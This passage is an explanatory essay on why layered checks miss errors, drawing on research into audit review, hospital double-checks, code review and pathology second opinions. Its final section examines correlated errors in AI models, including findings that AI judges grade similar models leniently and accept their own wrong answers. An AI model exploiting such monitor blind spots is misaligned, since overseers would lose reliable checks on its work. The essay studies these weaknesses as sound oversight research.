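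Another KPMG case is more like the missing warehouse. A financial company reviewed its own loan ratings every year, and KPMG tested that review as a control. The company's reviewers hadn't finished reviewing all the lending units in that year's plan, and KPMG failed to take this into account. But this company had an approved plan, so there was a list to compare the work with.

### How facts drop out of the file

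Some evidence never reaches the file because the auditor doesn't ask for it. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) summarises an experiment on young auditors dealing with more experienced client managers. Only 35 per cent asked the client's controller for more evidence when they had to ask face to face, compared with 69 per cent when they could email. Their working papers were often vague, which made it hard for a reviewer to notice the missing information.

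*A field based analysis of audit workpaper review*, a study of experienced public-sector auditors, found that seniors and managers adapted the presentation and content of their workpapers to suit whoever would review them. They were less likely to notice when their own juniors did the same. A manager known for checking arithmetic may therefore receive papers with perfect arithmetic and conclude that the rest of the work is sound.

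Even a complete file can mislead reviewers through the order of its documents. In *Working Paper Order Effects and Auditors' Going-Concern Decisions* (1992), Ricchiute found that this order affected partners' decisions about whether a company could stay in business. A senior who believes the company will survive could put evidence of its new bank loan at the front and evidence of the loss of its largest customer near the back. The partner would have all the facts but might still reach a different decision than if he had read about the customer first.

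### The errors that reviewers do catch

Review works better on errors that are visible in the audit file. Accounting researchers have studied the effects of review since at least 1985, when Trotman and Yetton published *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditor Judgments*. Later studies distinguish *mechanical* errors, such as a wrong total, from *conceptual* errors, such as a test that doesn't address the risk. For example, counting the bicycles on a company's list won't reveal any that the company left off.

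Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, gave auditors an invented set of working papers containing both conceptual and mechanical errors. Seniors identified the conceptual errors more accurately, and staff auditors the mechanical ones. The combined results of one senior and one staff auditor were better than those of two seniors or two staff auditors. Ramsay (1994) had found a similar difference between managers and seniors. Reviewers of different ranks are therefore useful partly because they miss different errors.

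In *Workpaper Reviews*, Bamber and Ramsay used 35 managers and 39 seniors to test whether each rank should look only for the errors it is best at finding. Those who looked for one kind of error worked more slowly and made more mistakes than those who looked for all kinds. This also matters for costs, since managers spend more than half their time on review.

Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, estimated how many fewer errors auditors find when they review as a team. They compared real teams with "nominal teams", which they created by pooling the errors that seniors and managers found working alone. When the auditors worked in the industry they specialised in, the nominal teams found more mechanical errors than the real teams, but not more conceptual ones. Outside their specialism, auditors were poor at finding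 errors, and the real teams found fewer errors of both kinds than the nominal teams.

Nominal teams are a useful benchmark because neither member can influence the other. The real teams' shortfall suggests that working together made their members miss some errors they would have found alone. The comparison doesn't show why, but managers may have trusted the seniors to catch the slips, or been distracted by the seniors' notes. Even so, the manager and the senior each caught errors that the other would have missed, so either one reviewing alone would have caught fewer.

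Reviewers are also too sure of their findings. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that staff auditors and seniors were about equally overconfident in their judgments about errors in working papers.

Experiments with planted errors probably make review look more effective than it is. Researchers have to plant errors that reviewers can find in the audit file, so a reviewer could catch all of them and still miss an error the file doesn't show, such as a fifth warehouse when the file lists only four.

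### The name on the memo

A working paper normally shows who prepared it. *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?* (Tan and Jamal, 2001) tested whether knowing this affects reviewers, using managers and seniors who were real colleagues. Each manager evaluated memos by two seniors, one the firm considered outstanding and one it considered average. The managers evaluated the memos first with the seniors' names on them, and later without the names.

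Average managers gave the outstanding seniors' memos better ratings than the average seniors' memos, but only when they could see the names. Managers the firm considered outstanding showed no such preference. If the better-regarded seniors had written noticeably better memos, the average managers should have preferred them even with the names hidden. The named round always came first, so managers who remembered their ratings may have repeated them in the second round, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

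Trusting a senior with a good record can be sensible, just as deferring to a stronger first reviewer can. But the manager is supposed to find out whether this memo is one of the exceptions, and she can't learn that from the record. If she checks less carefully whenever she sees a trusted name, she will miss the largest share of errors in the work of the firm's best people.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence on Audit Reviewers' Judgments?* (2015) found that the subordinate's competence affected the judgments of highly experienced managers and partners. The client's competence had no significant overall effect.

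Knowing the preparer can also help. *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) covers two kinds of preparer error. In a *classification error*, the preparer misjudges a single item in a sample, such as by marking an incorrect invoice as correct. In a *conclusion error*, she draws the wrong conclusion about all the invoices.

Reviewers who didn't know the preparer redid more of the work but found no more classification errors than reviewers who did. Reviewers who knew the preparer caught more of the conclusion errors on a complex task, but familiarity made no difference on a routine one. Perhaps they knew where she was likely to go wrong, or perhaps the other reviewers used up their attention on individual items. In either case, extra checking by someone who doesn't know the preparer doesn't guarantee a better review, though redoing the work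 may still be worthwhile in a different form.

### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors examine real audits after the firm has issued its report. These audits have already passed every internal layer of review, except in rare cases where the firm skipped the quality review. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of an inspection report, which lists audits where the inspectors believe the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct. None of KPMG's eight Part I.A audits in 2025 turned out to have an incorrect opinion.

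*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms. Four of these, known as the Big Four, audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the US stock market.

| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
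| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms often do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 46 per cent in 2023 and about 39 per cent in 2024.

Like affirmance rates, these percentages don't measure the miss rate. They cover only the problems left after internal review, and nobody outside the firm knows how many the reviewers had already fixed.

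The rates also don't apply to audits in general. Of the 64 KPMG audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025, it chose 48 because it considered them risky and 12 at random. The other four came from a special team that looks at emerging problems. All eight deficient audits were in the risky group. The random sample is too small to show that KPMG's ordinary audits are almost flawless, because 12 clean audits in a row would not be very surprising even if one in five were deficient.

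Across the firms it inspected, the PCAOB expected to put 37 per cent of its risk-based selections and 19 per cent of its random ones into Part I.A for 2024. For 2023 the figures were 40 and 39 per cent, so choosing risky audits made almost no difference that year. Inspectors also look at only part of each audit, usually the difficult part, and may miss deficiencies elsewhere. The published rate is biased upward because the inspected audits are riskier than most, and downward because the inspections are incomplete.

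The inspectors also depend on the file. They read the working papers and interview the audit team, but they have no direct access to the company's managers or its books. They would probably miss the fifth warehouse too, unless the staff auditor told them about it.

### When the quality reviewer misses it too

The PCAOB's closest measure of the last internal layer of review is how often it finds deficiencies in engagement quality reviews. The share of inspected firms with at least one such deficiency rose from 37 per cent in 2020 to 42 per cent in 2022. Among the six largest US firms, the share rose by 33 percentage points between 2021 and 2022, but two more firms would account for that whole increase.

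When inspectors still believe there is a problem after discussing it with the firm, they send a written comment. For 2021 and 2022, 82 per cent of their comments about quality reviews concerned reviewers who missed deficiencies that the inspectors later found. These deficiencies were in areas of significant risk, including fraud, which reviewers are specifically supposed to consider. Only 6 per cent concerned a reviewer's competence or objectivity.

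The 82 per cent partly reflects how inspectors look for these failures. They start with a deficient audit and then ask whether the quality reviewer should have caught the problem. Errors that both the reviewer and the inspectors miss don't appear in the figures. The percentage also describes the inspectors' comments, not all the reviews, so it doesn't mean that quality reviewers miss 82 per cent of errors.

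Still, the inspectors found the deficiencies largely from the same files the reviewers had, so incomplete records can't explain most of these failures. In one of 58 KPMG audits, the PCAOB found that the published audit report described procedures the firm had never performed. A reviewer could have discovered this by looking for those procedures in the working papers.

Lack of time is one possible reason. In June 2023 the PCAOB found that a firm had no adequate policies to keep partners' workloads low enough for them to review properly. *Audit Engagement Review* found that audit reports were more likely to contain errors when auditors were under time pressure, and less likely when the client was important to the firm. Companies whose audit reports contained errors were also more likely to correct misstatements in their accounts later. Errors in a published report are a rough sign of poor review,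 but researchers can count them without relying on inspectors.

A reviewer may also lack independence. In another case, from December 2022, a quality reviewer had carried out some of the procedures on two audits and written working papers himself, so he was reviewing his own work.

### Better audits or weaker inspections?

The fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20 to 8 per cent may mean their reviewers have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its own results. But inspectors are another layer of review, and the published rate would also fall if they missed more deficiencies or if someone removed their findings before publication. If audit quality hadn't changed, about three in five of the expected findings would have to have been missed or removed.

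*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that something like this may have happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, first to the board and then to the SEC. The four reports for 2024 all had the same date, but the dates of those for 2025 were spread over nine weeks, which might reflect such challenges. The post puts the odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000.

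That calculation rules out luck but doesn't show whether the cause was weak inspections or better audits. The post calls its own explanation speculative. A low rate is also less unusual than the recent trend suggests. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's combined rate was 12 per cent in 2020, and Ho and Flook report that Deloitte's was 4 per cent that year. However, the PCAOB published a staff study explaining the smaller improvement in 2024 but had published nothing similar for 2025 when the post appeared.

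The law keeps draft findings confidential, but the firms may disclose them to their clients' audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit. A committee could therefore ask its auditor which draft findings do not appear in the published report.

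## How an earlier check changes effort and attention in drug checks and code review

An audit manager who sees a trusted senior's name on a memo may read it less carefully, or she may read it carefully but concentrate on the issues the senior raised. Less careful reading makes her more likely to miss an error anywhere in the memo. Concentrating on the senior's issues may help her find more errors near them but fewer everywhere else. The remedies differ too, because more time won't help much if she spends it on those same issues.

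### Double checks on children's wards

Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses independently. The policy set out the procedure step by step, with a warning not to tell the checker anything about the medicine before the check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the children's charts to find errors.

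| What the nurses did when policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after the first nurse had supplied some of the answer | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Left the check incomplete or skipped it | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always did a double check, but hardly ever the kind the policy described. Researchers call the kind they usually did a *primed check*. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one, counting departures from manufacturers' instructions and hospital rules as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but this difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

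Given that interval, the true reduction in the odds could be as large as a third, which would be a useful benefit. The nurses also chose which checks to skip, and may have skipped the ones that mattered least. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checks would have worked better. But each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

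Second checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to request them. Policy didn't require a second check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one in 416 cases. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of these voluntary checks were also primed, so priming alone doesn't make a check useless. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure about something. A nurse with a particular doubt gives her colleague a specific question to answer. But nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

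*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why nurses check this way. One of the researchers, a pharmacist, spent 230 hours watching staff on three children's wards in the north of England. One nurse described the usual routine: "people show you the bottle and go, that's paracetamol, I want 3ml". The other nurse then says yes or no.

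Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and the rooms for preparing medicines were small. In one hospital, a computer on a trolley took up as much space as a person, so two nurses could barely work there together. The rules also seemed arbitrary to nurses. One explained that a salbutamol inhaler needed a single check, but the same inhaler with a yellow spacer attached needed two.

Some nurses also thought repeated checks were pointless. One had given a child the same dose for three shifts and argued that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This reasoning is sensible for the prescription, which hadn't changed, but weaker for the syringe, because somebody has to fill a new one each time.

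Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found similar reasons for lapses in double-checking across 14 studies from several countries: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, nobody free to help, and a belief that the check wasn't necessary. They also cite evidence that nurses deliberately skip checks when they trust their colleagues' accuracy. Those skipped checks are the clearest example of reduced effort, but many of the other lapses happen because hospitals give nurses too little time and space. Overworked appeal judges may let more rulings stand because they, too, lack time.

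In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the expected answer and has less to do. Observing a ward can't show how much each weakness contributes to the errors that get through.

### Does a second nurse find more errors?

Results from controlled trials are more encouraging than those from the Sydney wards. In the 2026 trial, pairs who checked separately found more of the planted drug errors than nurses working alone. In an earlier simulation by Douglass and colleagues, with intensive-care and emergency nurses, 7 of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check identified the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. The benefit was large, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed. In some of the pairs that failed, the first nurse had voiced a concern, but the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along.

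Nurses may check very little even in a simulation, where they know somebody is watching and usually have one patient and no ringing telephone. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on giving opioids safely, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. They checked the dose, the most common step, only 48 per cent of the time.

Other comparisons between hospitals are hard to interpret. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of recorded errors, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when there had been a double check. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug.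 Yet units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. Checking a few dangerous drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none. The units with targeted checks may have introduced them because they had already recorded many errors, or they may be better at recording errors.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is still not enough evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking. Based on the trials, a second nurse who actually checks probably catches some errors, but the Sydney results suggest that a rule requiring her signature may achieve much less.

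### Measuring effort directly

*Social loafing* is psychologists' term for people's tendency to work less hard in a team than alone. To measure it, researchers need to record both what people do and what they find.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had volunteers search for the letter E in blurred images designed to resemble mammograms. They had to move a small window across each image to sharpen it, so the computer could record how much of the image they inspected and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E. Some volunteers worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

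In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, the second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked. They knew somebody else had already searched the images but worked just as hard, uncovering 87 per cent of the image area, compared with 89 per cent for people working alone, and spending about as long on it. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, so two searching independently would be expected to find 64 per cent between them. The pairs found 71 per cent.

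In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, and they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors did. They found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. But the marks had already shown them where some targets were, so their total doesn't measure how well they found targets the first inspectors had missed.

Cymek's review of earlier experiments suggests that people adjust their effort to how good the first checker seems. In one experiment, people checked a document that somebody else had already corrected. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the checker had been less reliable. In another, researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced, but this made no difference to how many defects they found, probably because they could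 see that the colleague had missed a third of the defects.

Reducing effort in this way can be reasonable. If a good first checker leaves one error in a hundred pages and a poor one leaves ten, an hour spent checking the good one's work will find far fewer errors, and a busy reviewer might do better to spend that hour elsewhere. But as with trusted seniors in an audit, the reviewer will then miss the largest share of the errors left by the best first checkers.

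A person can also miss more errors while seeming to make the same effort. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect on the first 240 boards but missed five defects on the last 80.

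The students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and the students who worked alone found 4.2. So the miss rate was 34 per cent after the robot's check and 15 per cent without it. The nuclear handbook's formula gives a degree of dependence of about 0.22 for these rates, between the values for moderate and high dependence. Unlike in the drug trial, hard-to-spot errors can't explain this dependence, because both groups looked for the same five defects.

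Yet over the first three-quarters of the experiment, the two groups had spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area. They also rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students who worked after the robot kept moving the window across the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. A hospital or factory that checked only whether reviewers had opened every page would not notice such a drop in attention.

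The robot's red marks may also have drawn the students' attention away from unmarked parts of the boards. If so, reduced effort does not explain all of the loss.

### One comment on a piece of code

Code review is a good place to study steered attention because researchers can see which lines a reviewer comments on. Typically, a programmer submits a change to a program, and colleagues read it and comment before it becomes part of the product. Everyone can see each comment as soon as it is posted.

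Some reviewers say they use these comments to decide how much work to do. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers at work. One reported reading the discussion partly to find out whether "somebody already went deep into this, and my time is not even needed". This is a sensible way to share work if the colleague did review the code thoroughly and looked for the right things.

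Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether an earlier comment also changes what reviewers find. They gave 85 developers one of two short pieces of code, each containing two bugs of one kind and one of another. A random half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other two bugs.

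In one piece of code, the comment was about a missing value that would crash the program. Reviewers seldom check for missing values in the input to a piece of code, because they assume that whoever sends the input has checked it. In the other piece, the comment was about an unusual case that the program handled wrongly, which reviewers normally look for.

| Subject of the earlier comment | Found the similar bug, comment shown | Found the similar bug, comment hidden | Found the different bug, comment shown | Found the different bug, comment hidden |
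|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value (rarely looked for) | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Unusual case (normally looked for) | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

About 62 per cent of developers who saw the comment about a missing value found the similar bug, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't see it. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from other bugs, so there is no reason to hide the comments.

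The evidence for the reminder is strong, but the evidence against distraction is weaker. In both pieces of code, developers who saw the comment found the different bug slightly less often. Overall, 63 per cent of them found it, compared with 71 per cent of those who saw no comment. The groups were small, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 28 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

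The earlier reviewer in this experiment was also right. No participant saw a comment that called faulty code correct, or an approval from a colleague who had missed all three bugs, so the experiment can't show how a wrong approval affects the next reviewer. The trial of skin biopsies comes closer, because doctors saw wrong diagnoses and some abandoned their own correct ones.

Approvals in real projects are harder to interpret. Spadini and colleagues describe an analysis by Thongtanunam and Hassan of tens of thousands of code changes in two open-source projects, where reviewers could see one another's votes. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers was linked to how prone the change was to defects, although other factors had a stronger link. This is consistent with earlier votes influencing later ones, but it doesn't show that anyone copied, because reviewers would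 also agree about an obviously good change without seeing each other's votes.

Attention can shift even without an earlier verdict. Fregnan and colleagues, cited by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, found that developers were worse at detecting defects in the files a review tool showed last. The order of papers in an audit file has a similar effect.

### Starting from an AI's review

Many programmers now receive an AI-written review before a human colleague looks at their code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the human review. They planted bugs, duplicated code, misleading documentation and other problems in small programs, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers.

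In a third of the reviews, developers wrote the review from scratch. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could edit, delete or add to. In the remaining third, they received a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review but told the developers it came from an AI, to find out how people would treat a much better tool.

| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
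|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the supplied review (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated each problem's severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the additional ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments praised a piece of code and suggested that it might benefit from more explanation. ChatGPT missed a serious bug in a number-conversion program, which used base 8 instead of base 16.

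Starting from an AI review didn't save time either. Those reviews took longer on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct.

On average, ChatGPT had already listed 42 per cent of the planted problems, so the developers added very few. As a rough estimate, out of 100 planted problems, ChatGPT would miss 58 and the developers would find only 8 of those, bringing the total to 50. Their miss rate on those 58 would be about 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for developers who started from nothing. If a developer and ChatGPT had reviewed the code separately and combined their lists, they would have found 71 of the 100, provided that their misses were independent.

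This estimate probably exaggerates the harm. It combines an average with a median, and the problems that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people to find too. The developers also kept looking, adding nearly five problems of their own to each of ChatGPT's reviews, though few were the planted ones. The study was too small to rule out that the AI review considerably raised or lowered the odds of finding a planted problem. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) concludes from the result that AI reviews are counterproductive, which is too strong. The developers found about as many planted problems with ChatGPT's review as without it, though they might have expected to find more.

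Developers commented on about as many lines with an AI review as without one, but those who started from the same AI review tended to choose the same lines, while those who started without one covered more of the program. This is the clearest sign that the AI review steered their attention. The overlap matters most when a company relies on several reviewers. If three colleagues all begin with the same AI review, the third will add less than if they had all worked independently.

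GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would leave fewer problems for people to find. Developers given complete reviews kept nearly everything on the list, which shows part of what might happen with a better model. But those lists included every planted problem, so the experiment couldn't test whether developers would notice a rare omission. The circuit-board experiment did test this, and people who had grown used to perfect marks from the robot missed more than twice as many of its omissions as people who worked alone.

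### When an earlier comment helps

Spadini's developers saw one comment about one bug, while Tufano's received a list that averaged about nine problems when ChatGPT wrote it. One comment can remind a reviewer to look for similar mistakes in the rest of the code. A long list looks like a finished review, so a reviewer may be tempted to go through it item by item and stop at the end. The experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the comments supposedly came from a person or an AI, so the length of the list may not be the whole explanation.

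An earlier comment is most useful when it is correct and concerns a kind of error the reviewer wouldn't have thought of, especially if the same error occurs elsewhere. It adds little if she would have looked for it anyway. It is most likely to narrow her search when it comes with many other comments and the remaining errors are of a different kind or in a different place.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review. A reviewer who had forgotten to look for missing values could still learn this from the comments and go back through the code to find more. This would take some extra time, because she and the AI would often find the same bugs. Spadini and colleagues raise the same objection to hiding human comments, and add that programmers would learn less from one another.

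## Errors that survive an independent second look

The first reviewer's comments can't sway a second reviewer who finishes her own review before seeing them. But she can still make the same mistake for the same reasons. Two pathologists may have learned from the same textbook and be looking at the same misleading slide, and two AI judges may run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

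### Skin biopsies read separately

Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, estimated how much blind second opinions improve the diagnosis of moles and melanomas. Each of 187 pathologists independently diagnosed 48 of 240 biopsies, using the same five-class scale as in the trial of earlier diagnoses. The researchers then used a computer to combine these readings into second opinions for every possible combination of three readers, about 11.6 million. When two readers disagreed, the researchers added a third reading and took the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed, as Kerr and colleagues did.

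Three experts agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. A single reader's diagnosis differed from it 47.9 per cent of the time, and second opinions on every case lowered this to 44.8 per cent. The last column of the table is calculated from the single readers' error rates, assuming that readers err independently and that all biopsies in a class are equally hard to diagnose.

| Reference diagnosis | Wrong, one reader | Wrong after second opinions | Expected if errors were independent |
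|---|---|---|---|
| I: harmless or mildly abnormal mole | 7.8% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 75.3% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 59.6% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 57.2% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 27.9% | 26.0% | 19.0% |

In classes II and III, the results match the calculation almost exactly, so second opinions would have failed even if the readers' errors were independent. Most readers working alone chose too mild a diagnosis (63 per cent in class II and 54 per cent in class III), and a vote confirms a mistake that most reviewers make.

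Most readers recognised the Class V melanomas, so second opinions should have cut the error rate from 28 to 19 per cent. It fell only to 26 per cent, probably because the errors were concentrated on a few slides that misled many readers.

Across all classes, second opinions cut the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent, but the share that were too mild stayed at about 42 per cent. Second opinions removed only the errors that few readers made.

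Specialist training made more difference than extra readers did.

| First reader | Later readers | Wrong, all classes | Wrong, class IV | Wrong, class V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pathologist | None | 52.8% | 66.2% | 29.4% |
| General pathologist | General pathologists | 50.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% |
| General pathologist | Dermatopathologists | 40.7% | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Dermatopathologist | None | 40.5% | 43.5% | 25.7% |
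| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologists | 36.7% | 38.5% | 25.4% |

A general pathologist who got second opinions from specialists did about as well as one specialist alone. For the thicker melanomas, specialists who got second opinions from other specialists were still wrong a quarter of the time.

Second opinions can do harm if laboratories request them selectively. When the researchers added second opinions only for cases that the first reader had put in class V, the error rate for thicker melanomas rose from 27.9 to 33.6 per cent. Later readers could overturn a correct class V diagnosis, but they never saw the melanomas that the first reader had put in a lower class.

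The overall error rates don't apply to an ordinary laboratory, because the researchers chose many difficult cases. Some of the errors are debatable. As Piepkorn and colleagues explain, features such as the size and symmetry of a growth vary continuously, and pathologists must decide for themselves how much abnormality is enough. A pathologist who sets that threshold higher than the three experts did will be counted as wrong on many class II moles, and so will colleagues who trained in the same way.

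### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time. They will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions, whereas for two models that are right half of the time the minimum is 25 per cent. The researchers therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

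similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent and they would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3 per cent, so the expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is 14.7 / 34.7, or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

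Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity also affected grading. The AI judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent.

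*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with no known connection. Random picking is a low baseline, though, because exam writers include wrong options that look right, and these might mislead people as well as models.

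In a comparison of AI judges, Rao and Callison-Burch studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted score and writes no explanation. From each of seven sets of graded ratings, they took the 12 verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, then checked how three ordinary AI judges had scored the same items. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 per cent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The share stayed between 94.8 and 97.2 per cent when the judges read all the criteria at once, reasoned for longer, or were replaced with more expensive models from the same makers.

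To estimate how often the judges would repeat an error if their errors were independent, the researchers counted how often each judge gave that same score to other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline, which allows for the possibility that all the judges simply mark harshly, was about 50 per cent. The judges repeated 86.5 per cent of the confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, compared with an expected 47.9 per cent. Confident errors are an extreme sample, however. Across all of Jev's errors on graded criteria, the repeats exceeded the baseline by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the set.

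More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean more shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split shared error into a part due to each model's error rate and a part due to correlation. If both models have the same error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ* (rho), then

share of cases that both get wrong = *e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

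Two weak models with error rates of 30 per cent and a correlation of 0.3 would both be wrong on 15.3 per cent of cases. Two better models with error rates of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.6 would both be wrong on only 6.4 per cent. But the second of the weak models misses 51 per cent of the first one's errors, while the second of the better models misses 64 per cent. Users of the better pair get fewer wrong answers, and a checker that catches a smaller share of them. (Dividing the formula by *e* gives the nuclear handbook's equation, with *ρ* as the degree of dependence.)

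This also explains why a drop in correlation can do little to reduce shared errors. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent.

A checker's miss rate can rise even if its mistakes become no more correlated with the model's. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a fixed checker misses a larger share of errors as the model it checks improves, because the remaining errors are subtler.

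When the first and second layers are the same model, the second can still miss the first's errors even if it doesn't know who wrote the answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh conversation and without knowing which model had produced them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for lenient judges and for errors that would fool any judge.

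### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures, except the arithmetic in the last formula, depend on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong on a question that two models both answer correctly, a researcher will count a shared error.

Errors in the answer key can make models' mistakes look much more correlated than they are. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions, independently of each other, and the answer key is also wrong on 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 questions, both models are wrong on two or three, but both are marked wrong on about 45 that they answered correctly. Their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.45, when the true figure is zero. If the models were each wrong on 30 per cent of questions, the same faulty key would produce a correlation of only 0.03. Bad labels alone could therefore make models look more alike as they improve,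 which may explain some of the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

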